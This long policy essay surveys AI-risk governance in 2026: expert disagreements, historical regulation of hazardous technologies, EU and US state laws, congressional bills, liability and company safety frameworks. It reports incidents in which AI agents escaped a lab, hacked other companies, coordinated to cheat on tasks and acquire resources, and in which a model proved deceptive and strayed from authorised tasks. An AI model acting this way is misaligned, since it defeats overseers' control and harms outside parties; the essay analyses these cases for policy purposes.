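Someone who can't decide between these pictures still has reason to act. If partial measures are equally likely to halve the yearly risk or do nothing, adopting them at once removes 7.5 percentage points on average instead of 15. The choice is harder when a measure suited to one picture can do damage in the other. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence but would also concentrate power, while spreading open models would help defenders but could make a superintelligence impossible to contain. They doubt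 that a compromise would work and prefer to start with measures that help either way, such as incident reporting, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.

### What the main camps think is still possible

Events in 2026 gave every side new evidence. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount the main ones in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. By March Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that could hack as well as a nation state, and in April it announced Project Glasswing to try to prevent a security crisis. In May AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI and soon reached the internet. In July they hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

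Narayanan and Kapoor are the most optimistic of the main writers on this question. They expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades, leaving time to adapt, because companies have to turn new methods into products and customers have to reorganise their work around them. Attackers can use new methods without such reorganisation. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), and base their argument there on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. Programs that find security flaws automatically have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Yet they became mainly a tool for defenders, who have better access to their own systems. The early internet was much less secure, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

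Kapoor and Narayanan therefore prefer resilience to limits on who can obtain powerful AI, which they call nonproliferation. Like Koonin, they see no physical bottleneck for AI comparable to the enriched uranium needed for a nuclear bomb, so they expect restrictions to delay access by a few months at most and to need ever more intrusive enforcement. A society that relied on restrictions alone would be badly exposed once they failed. The weakness of this position is that resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that the US government is poor at such work.

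Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan sounded more urgent by November. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they still expect people and organisations to set the pace of change, but they call resilience the most neglected defence and write that it "must become central". This is hard to reconcile with Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, which rate preparation for catastrophic risks as "on track". Kapoor and colleagues also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents had written, so Kapoor and colleagues conclude that AI cannot yet do open-ended research. Jurkovic's reading of the METR assessment suggests otherwise, but the two findings may be compatible, since AI can greatly speed up a laboratory's work while people still choose the questions.

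Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, now leads AVERI, an organisation that promotes outside audits of AI companies. He thinks much of the available time is already gone. In his early 2026 essay *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, he recalls warning in late 2024 that the US needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025, which it did not get. He argues that the best remaining goal is to remove 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort that a slower and better prepared world would have made. In the illustration above, cutting the yearly risk by 80% immediately would leave an 8% chance of catastrophe over 20 years.

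Brundage wants policymakers to practice triage by concentrating on the worst cases, such as an engineered pandemic that kills billions, a takeover by AI systems or a stable worldwide dictatorship. He expects society to suffer some of the lesser disasters, including a very unjust economic transition. He would also prioritize audits. There aren't enough qualified auditors to examine hundreds of companies, so he would have them examine a few dozen at most, on a narrow set of risks, and do it well. The seventieth most capable company would not be audited, even though he agrees that it may be dangerous within a year or so.

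Brundage admits that even this much may not be possible. He thinks it might be, because hardly anyone wants to kill everyone, AI companies have a selfish interest in basic caution, and AI can help with safety research and defence. He also argues that the belief among insiders that nothing can pass in an election year is a self-fulfilling prophecy. He wrote before the summer's incidents, which fit his complaint that companies in a hurry cut corners.

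Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are the best-known pessimists, but they don't think it is too late either. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), which they wrote with several colleagues, argues that human extinction is the expected result if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, but that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can prevent it. They see no reason for AI to stop at the human level. In Go, AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year. If AI's general ability rose that abruptly, people would have very little time to learn from serious but survivable failures.

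The incidents of 2026 have not changed this view. MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), reports that its researchers compared four ways of governing AI and found that only a global halt to frontier development avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. MIRI has also drafted a sample treaty for such a halt. In September, Yudkowsky and colleagues described how groups of OpenAI's agents had coordinated over the summer to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and had chosen leaders.

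Both sides can find support in these incidents. Society survived them and can repair the weaknesses they exposed, which is consistent with the view that AI failures come in degrees. But they happened at a leading company with strong reasons to prevent them, and the public learned their full extent only weeks later. Evidence on whether controls that work on today's agents keep working on more capable ones would be much more useful for deciding between the two sides.

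The disagreement does not justify inaction. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers among the measures both sides already accept, but as of May they had seen no concrete federal action on any of them.

### Technologies that societies controlled late

History is the other main source of evidence. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) introduces Narayanan as someone who thinks AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies that they can provide a road map. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a different lesson from the past. Their book, as quoted in Shariatmadari's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), lists leaded petrol among the catastrophic risks that people "minimised and ignored". Shariatmadari responds by citing failed predictions of catastrophe, including Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would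 destroy humanity by 2010, but he accepts that someone with a poor record can still be right.

The history of leaded petrol supports both sides, because governments ignored the danger for half a century and then removed it. The table compares leaded petrol with two other technologies that societies brought under control late and one that is still not under control.

| Technology | First clear warning | Main binding rule | Measured effect | Years from warning to effect |
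|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol in the US | 1925 | Limits from 1973 | Average lead in blood down 78% by about 1990 | About 65 |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Production of the main group almost ended by 2010 | 36 |
| Unsafe cars in the US | 1930s | Federal law of 1966 | Deaths per mile driven down 80% by 2014 | About 80 |
| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels | 1965 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Emissions more than 60% above their 1990 level | No fall yet |

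American companies began selling petrol with added lead in 1923 because it made engines run smoothly. After several refinery workers died, public health scientists warned a federal conference in 1925 that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the population. An official committee found no grounds for a ban, and for the next four decades the industry paid for most of the research. Leaded petrol was phased out partly because new cars from 1975 had catalytic converters to reduce smog. Lead ruins these converters, so refiners had to supply unleaded fuel. Average lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, mostly because petrol contained less lead, but also because manufacturers stopped sealing food cans with it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

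Governments acted faster to protect the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. The treaty set a timetable for cuts and restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside. It gave poorer countries more time and, later, money. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. The treaty has also survived cheating. When emissions of one CFC rose again after 2012, researchers used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon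 fell.

Cars have become much safer without being banned. American doctors were asking for seat belts and padded dashboards in the 1930s, but Congress didn't pass a safety law until 1966, after well over a million people had died on US roads. Deaths per 100 million miles driven then fell from 5.5 to 1.1 by 2014. The law doesn't explain the whole drop, because the rate had already been falling for decades as roads and medical care improved. Still, the US road safety agency estimates that safety technology in vehicles saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. Much of this depended on people's habits. New cars had seat belts from 1968, but only about one driver in seven wore one in the early 1980s, before states began to require it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) gives two similar British examples, pedestrian collisions and smoking, both of which rose for years and then fell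 as society adapted.

Efforts to limit greenhouse gases have partly failed. Scientific advisers warned President Johnson about carbon dioxide in 1965, and governments have been negotiating since about 1990, yet emissions from fossil fuels have continued to rise. They come from almost every part of the economy, and a country that cuts them bears the whole cost while every country shares the benefit. Still, late and partial measures have done some good. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the world was heading for 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected about 2.8°C under current policies, partly because solar and wind power had become cheap.

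### Which conditions for success AI meets

One thing the successes had in common was that a fairly small number of companies made the product, so regulators knew whom to regulate. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. Similarly, few companies train frontier models, but many people can run and modify open-weight models. Kapoor and Narayanan add that one technical breakthrough could make training much cheaper, which would quickly increase the number of producers.

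Substitutes made the bans affordable. Refiners had other ways to raise the quality of petrol, and chemical companies found replacements for CFCs, though some of these turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Substitutes are harder to find for AI, because the useful skill is often the dangerous one. A model that can't find flaws in software, for example, can't help the people who repair it. For some uses, though, a company can often switch to an older model, or to an agent that needs a person's approval before it acts, and lose only some speed. Cars are a more encouraging comparison, because regulators made them safer without replacing them.

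Regulators could also measure the harm. Doctors tested blood for lead, satellites tracked the ozone hole and police counted road deaths. Some harms from AI are about as easy to count, including crashes of self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor think this helps to explain why caution has benefited companies in that industry. Waymo, which had a strong safety culture, moved ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation systems do and regulators have been slow to act. Weaker critical thinking and the gradual concentration of power seem similarly hard to measure. A permanent loss of control over AI differs from both kinds of harm, because regulators might have no clear measurement of it until the catastrophe had happened.

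Trade rules made the ozone treaty enforceable because a country that refused to join lost access to the chemicals and the market for them. Governments could use similar rules to restrict AI training, since customs officers can stop shipments of chips, but not to restrict finished models. Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls on chips reasonable but doubt that they can keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available. Trade rules matter less when the harm stays within one country, as it did with unsafe cars. The US did not need a treaty to require seat belts, and countries do not need one to prepare their banks and hospitals for AI risks.

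Rivalry did not prevent risk reduction in any of these cases. Narayanan and Kapoor list other industries in which American companies once competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation. Companies stopped competing this way when regulation made them pay for the harm they caused. This is good evidence that regulation can reduce frequent accidents with identifiable victims, but weaker evidence that it can prevent a catastrophe whose damage no company could pay for and that courts might not survive.

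Time is the condition that AI most clearly fails to meet. Every success in the table took more than 30 years from the first warning to the result, and the delay was tolerable only in that society survived it. By contrast, open-weight AI models are only months behind the most advanced models. The sample is also biased, because nobody would be left to study how well societies had controlled a technology that caused a permanent global catastrophe. But societies spent most of those 30-plus years deciding whether to act. In 1985, the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90% and gave them less than a year to do it.

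## What can laws on AI developers change?

The 1985 American order cut the lead in petrol quickly because it set an exact limit on how much refiners could add. Most laws on AI developers instead require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but let them decide how safe a model has to be. Members of Congress have proposed much stronger rules, including official approval before a model is released.

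### How the legal tools work

A disclosure law requires a developer to publish how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. The law relies on other people to act on this information. Customers and investors can compare companies, employees can tell when managers break the plan, and a court can hold the company to it. But a company can comply with the law by publishing a weak plan and following it.

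Incident reporting laws require developers to tell officials about failures they would rather keep private. This helps most when other companies have the same weakness, since officials can warn them in time. Binding safety standards go further, because the government decides what is safe enough and punishes developers whose models fall short. These standards are hard to write while researchers still disagree about how to measure the danger.

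Licensing and emergency orders can both stop a model, but they lead to different results when nobody understands the model's dangers. Licensing keeps such a model in the laboratory, because the developer may not release it until officials approve it. Under an emergency power, the model reaches the public, since officials can block it only by showing that it is dangerous.

Suppose 5 of 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 4 of them but wrongly fails 10 of the 95 safe ones. A licensing office that relied on this test would stop 4 dangerous models, delay 10 safe ones and license the fifth dangerous one. Preventing an engineered pandemic would easily justify delaying ten safe products, but preventing some fraud might not. Licensing therefore makes most sense for the few models that could do the greatest damage.

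The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk" (*Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A catastrophe here means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and each renewal would need a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day for each violation.

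The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The weakness of both is that the company holds most of the evidence. Officials can hardly stop a dangerous model they don't know about, so they need information from incident reports, inspectors or auditors to use an emergency power.

Liability makes the developer pay for damage after it happens. A company that expects to pay has a reason to look for effective precautions itself, including ones no regulator has thought of.

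### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act became law in 2024 and sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth ban, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, starts in December 2026. Uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding on loans are legal but "high-risk", and the companies involved must manage the risks, keep records and arrange human oversight.

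Most of these high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as surgical robots. If a faulty CV-sorting program rejects a job applicant in 2026, the applicant therefore has less protection than lawmakers had planned.

The EU began enforcing its rules for developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a date the amendment left unchanged, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). These developers have had to document their models and publish a summary of their training data since August 2025. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk" also has to test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law presumes such a risk if training took more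 than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) calculations. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, impose fines, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The law gives little detail on how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice fills this in. *Simple summary of AI safety laws* explains that companies can follow the Code to show compliance, although it is not part of the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused and has to show compliance in other ways.

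On paper, these powers are much stronger than any in the American state laws. But the Commission has had them for only four months, and it can be slow to act. It issued its first fine under another recent technology law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2025, two years after opening the case against the social network X.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that it mainly requires each large developer to publish a plan for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. These are risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The law forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees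 who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements but a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Developers of models presumed risky above 10²⁵ training operations | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
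| SB 53 (California) | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |

For a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European fine is $600 million. California's fine of $1 million per violation is less than half an hour's revenue, so a company that considered only the fine might decide to break the law and pay it. Publicity and the risk of a lawsuit probably matter more.

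Illinois enacted a third law, SB 315, in 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two because all three rely on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. AEI thinks mandatory transparency is the right first step because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. The law lets companies design their own precautions, since they have most of the expertise, and gives the state ways to check their claims. SB 53 should also produce evidence for later, stricter laws, which is a sensible answer to the evidence dilemma. But the study treats it as only a first step. It recommends that California strengthen its capacity to assess models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and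 prepare for recursive self-improvement.

The state laws already leave an important gap in incident reporting. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, they generally cover only incidents that cause actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, and cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls. They might therefore not require a report if a group of AI agents broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, even though officials need to know about such warning signs.

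It is much less clear whether these laws have changed what companies do. The leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53, so having a framework today is weak evidence that the law works. SB 53 adds a penalty for breaking one. Singer and colleagues describe choices California still has to make in implementing the law, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. The state will publish its first anonymized summary of those reports in 2027, which should show whether companies are telling officials things the public did not know. SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so disclosure did not prevent that failure.

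### Three bills in Congress

In 2023 OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the politics then shifted until the federal government was opposing state attempts to regulate frontier AI. By December 2026 Congress was considering licensing again. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

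| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests models | What can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, two Democrats and one Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary, who can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill by the Democrat Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | No release without official approval |
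| FRONTIER Act, revised | House bill by the Democrat Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | A government order against a dangerous model |

MONITOR is the only full licensing system of the three, and would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. SAFE would set binding safety standards and require companies to test models before using them internally, as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because an agent that writes a company's code can do damage before it is released. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards.

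FRONTIER's earlier version shows why the standard matters. It called for auditors to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $500 billion would pass despite a 2% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is only $200 billion. Many people would refuse that gamble, particularly those who would be harmed by the disaster but get few of the benefits.

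Any of these bills would also need a competent agency. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill created the official in charge in a single line of its definitions and would have given that official 180 days to write the required rules. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the same version dropped an earlier draft's strong whistleblower protections, though it set up a confidential channel for reporting incidents. Employees are less likely to use such a channel if their employer can punish them for it.

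Of the three, only SAFE includes a broad liability rule, which would make developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of SAFE's other measures would take effect after 18 months, in mid-2028 at the earliest.

### SAFE's limits on the growth of capabilities

The most unusual part of SAFE would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit the pace of AI development. Hashim and colleagues quote a clause that would allow it to require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could instead limit the inputs to frontier model development, such as computing power. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

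A limit on capabilities might use a general test score. If CAISI allowed a company to advance at half the recent rate on Epoch AI's index, a step as large as the one from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 would take about 14 months instead of seven. But a company close to its limit would have reason to want low scores, and models are getting better at recognising tests. A general score might also hide a sudden jump in one dangerous skill.

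Inputs are easier to check, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use. But a limit on computing power gets weaker as methods improve. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, then after three years a company could use a fixed supply to get results that would have needed eight times as much at the start. CAISI would have to keep tightening the limit or combine it with limits on capabilities.

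Despite these problems, the clause addresses a weakness of voluntary restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pace themselves only if they can see what their rivals are building. Government evaluators inside every leading American company would make cheating harder, and a common limit would keep companies from losing ground to American rivals by obeying it. They could still lose ground to foreign competitors, so the case for using the power aggressively depends partly on what other countries do.

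### Should federal law override the states?

For most of 2026, the main dispute over a federal AI law was about preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, the Trump America AI Act, would have overridden at least some state laws. In June OpenAI proposed copying the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempting the states, a plan it called "reverse federalism", according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

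That same week the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to LawAI, Obernolte had looked for a Democratic partner for months, and Trahan agreed to join him after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have blocked state laws for three years. DLA Piper's *US Federal* concluded that it could override all three state laws on frontier developers. State attorneys general could still have sued for penalties, but according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the federal government could have frozen any such lawsuit by filing its own.

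On 16 June, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They warned that it would restrict what legislators could do while AI was advancing quickly.

The case for one national standard is reasonable because a developer usually releases the same model in every state, and fifty different reporting forms would not make it safer. But this justifies replacing state laws with a federal law at least as strong, not blocking state laws in the hope that a federal law will be adequate. At its recent rate, the AI frontier would advance in three years by more than five times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and states that were blocked from legislating could not respond to anything they learned in that time.

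The July version of FRONTIER narrowed the preemption to transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, and the December bills would leave stronger state laws in place. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling". This is a large change in six months, but preemption may well return in exchange for Republican votes.

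Companies are also still trying to influence the outcome, and a developer that asks for regulation may want a mild version of it. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considers it much weaker than FRONTIER and fears that passing it would prevent stronger regulation later.

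### Liability and California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

An allegation like this resembles a claim of negligence. To win, the injured party normally has to show that the company owed others a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this caused a foreseeable harm. There is no settled standard yet for what a reasonable developer of AI agents does. The safety plans that companies publish under SB 53 could help create one, because a court can ask whether a company followed its own plan and whether its rivals did more.

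Foreseeability may be just as difficult to establish. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", which suggests nobody could have expected it, but California can point to years of warnings about AI systems escaping their tests. Whatever the court decides, the next developer whose agents escape will find it much harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen this.

Another obstacle is that developers hold most of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, notes in a model law on product liability that only developers have full access to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. It also argues that courts apply existing product law to AI inconsistently because legislators wrote it for physical goods.

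Strict liability removes some of these difficulties because the injured party has to prove only that the model caused the harm, not that the developer was careless. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would apply this rule to catastrophic harm from frontier models, which it treats as an ultra-hazardous activity. According to the institute's summary of the bill (2026), developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to their customers, and injured people would have six years to sue after discovering the injury.

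But no form of liability can make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion faces a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, and could remove the danger for $20 billion. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the precaution is worth buying. The company can lose only $1 trillion, though, so its own expected loss is $10 billion, and it would not spend the $20 billion if it considered only money. Insurance might not solve this problem either, since few insurers would accept a possible loss of that size.

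One remedy is to penalise near misses heavily. LawAI argues that developers should face consequences for smaller harms that suggest a catastrophe was reasonably likely. If the developer in the example also had a 10% chance of a serious near miss, for which a court would make it pay $200 billion, its expected loss would rise by $20 billion to $30 billion. A precaution that prevented both outcomes would then be worth its price. California's lawsuit may show whether courts will treat a limited incident this seriously.

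LawAI considers the effect on innovation the best argument against strict liability, and replies that developers would pay only for harm they cause. That reply is only partly convincing, because a developer does not collect all the benefits of its model. If a model brings its users $100 billion of benefits and causes $30 billion of harm, while its maker earns $20 billion, full liability would keep a useful product off the market. The innovation argument is much weaker for catastrophic harm, which can exceed the model's total benefits. But liability deters too little in those cases, so governments have to rely mainly on licensing or binding standards.

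### Outdated thresholds, compliance costs and moving abroad

Laws that apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation can go out of date quickly. A more efficient method might produce an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, and developers can improve a model after training by letting it reason for longer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules based on particular models and rules based on particular uses both face serious objections. Entity-based regulation instead applies to a company as a whole if, for example, it spends a great deal on AI research. It can cover the company's security, unreleased models and internal use of AI, whatever training method the company uses.

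The July version of FRONTIER combined the two approaches. Every developer with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations had some duties. The heaviest duties applied to companies with revenue above $5 billion that had also spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Officials could raise these thresholds, but they would have to ask Congress to lower them. They may need to lower the computation threshold as training becomes more efficient.

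Spending is also an imperfect guide to danger, because a company may spend far less to reach an ability than the first company to reach it did. A law could instead cover any company that spends above a certain amount or has a model that shows a dangerous capability in tests. The second condition would cover a cheap but dangerous model, but only after somebody had tested it.

Compliance costs are a stronger objection to rules about uses than to rules about frontier developers. The EU's high-risk duties reach employers, banks and schools that have no AI specialists, and the Carnegie Endowment cites the EU law as evidence that rules about uses can be the more onerous kind. For a frontier developer that spends $1 billion on AI over three years, compliance at $10 million a year would be only 3% of its spending. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican Scott Franklin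 praises FRONTIER for sparing smaller firms. Delay probably hurts a large developer more than paperwork does, but a rule that delays its rivals equally removes much of the competitive harm.

A developer might also move to a country with weaker rules, as Koonin warned, but it may not escape the stricter ones, because these laws generally apply wherever a model is offered, even if its developer is based elsewhere. The EU's rules cover foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, and a developer that left California to escape American law would still need American customers. It would also have to find enough electricity, chips and specialists in its new location.

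The threat of losing market access is weaker against companies that do not need the market. A developer can keep a model out of Europe and use it for its own research at home, where EU officials cannot inspect it. A foreign group that gives away an open-weight model has no sales to lose, and copies of the model will remain in use even if a court eventually fines the group.

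## How much do company commitments, government testing and outside audits achieve?

In the United States, the company that built a frontier model still decides whether to release it, because Congress has not passed a licensing law. The company's safety rules, government testers and outside auditors can influence that choice, but the company's leaders make the final decision.

### How a safety framework works

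A safety framework is a company's written plan for dealing with dangerous AI capabilities. It lists these capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or automating AI research, and sets a threshold for each. The company tests new models against these thresholds. If a model crosses one, the company has to add particular safeguards before releasing it, and sometimes before its own staff can use it widely.

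For example, a threshold might be the ability to give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. Testers could ask the model for such help, have biologists grade the answers, and compare how well novices do with and without the model. A model that crossed the threshold would need filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of its parameters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a separate threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

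Tests become less useful as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic's best tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to tell them apart. A company then has to rely on softer evidence, such as its own researchers' estimates of how much the model helps them.

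Company leaders make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal safety group studies the results and makes a recommendation, which leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the process. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One careless company could therefore lower the standards of the others, much as the racing argument predicts.

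### Do commitments hold when they become expensive?

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

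This is good evidence that a company's own tests can stop a release. But the delay was short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). OpenAI was also under unusual pressure, two months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its executives had apparently dismissed earlier internal safety warnings, months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a New York Times report described in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

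Anthropic has weakened a commitment that could have cost it much more. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once required the company to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control, whatever its rivals did. According to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, the third version dropped this promise. Calvin also objects that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on how it uses its models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his list of criticisms along with a long reply from Dario Amodei.

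Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. He describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that it can build AI responsibly. He thinks this works much better if the company is at the frontier. He also lists safety measures that cost Anthropic money, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering requests about biology very aggressively.

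Calvin and Amodei can both be right, because the costs on Amodei's list were limited. A company can estimate what it will lose by delaying one product or turning away some customers. But a company that stops while its rivals continue could lose its place in the market, and Anthropic gave up its promise to stop alone.

Companies can also change their thresholds, as Anthropic did for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its first and second risk reports of 2026. Such changes may be sensible, since early thresholds were often vague. But when a company writes the threshold, runs the test and can revise either one, it can easily avoid ever having to stop.

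A company may also miss a commitment without noticing. Anthropic disclosed in August that its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse had had a gap for eleven months. Classifiers are smaller programs that look for dangerous requests and answers. The company therefore raised its past assessment of that risk. No rival
 had pressured Anthropic to leave the gap open, so better incentives alone would not have closed it without someone checking whether the safeguard worked.

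### Government testing before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks AI developers to let the government assess their most advanced models before release. The framework is voluntary (CGTN, 2026). Trump had shelved an earlier version less than two weeks before, but changed his mind when senior aides argued that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, the earlier version would have required access 90 days before release, and the final order reduced this to 30 days.

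Officials met Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies at the White House in early August to settle the details of the framework. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a testing window of up to 30 days, confidentiality for the companies, and a classified threshold for which models are covered. If "up to" is accurate, a developer could hand over its model a week before release and still comply. A week might be enough to repeat known tests, but probably not to investigate a surprising result.

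*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government has not published the framework and that smaller AI companies are unhappy about this. Secrecy has some justification, because a public list of tests would help developers train their models to pass. But outsiders also can't tell whether a model was tested, what officials found, or whether the company fixed any problems.

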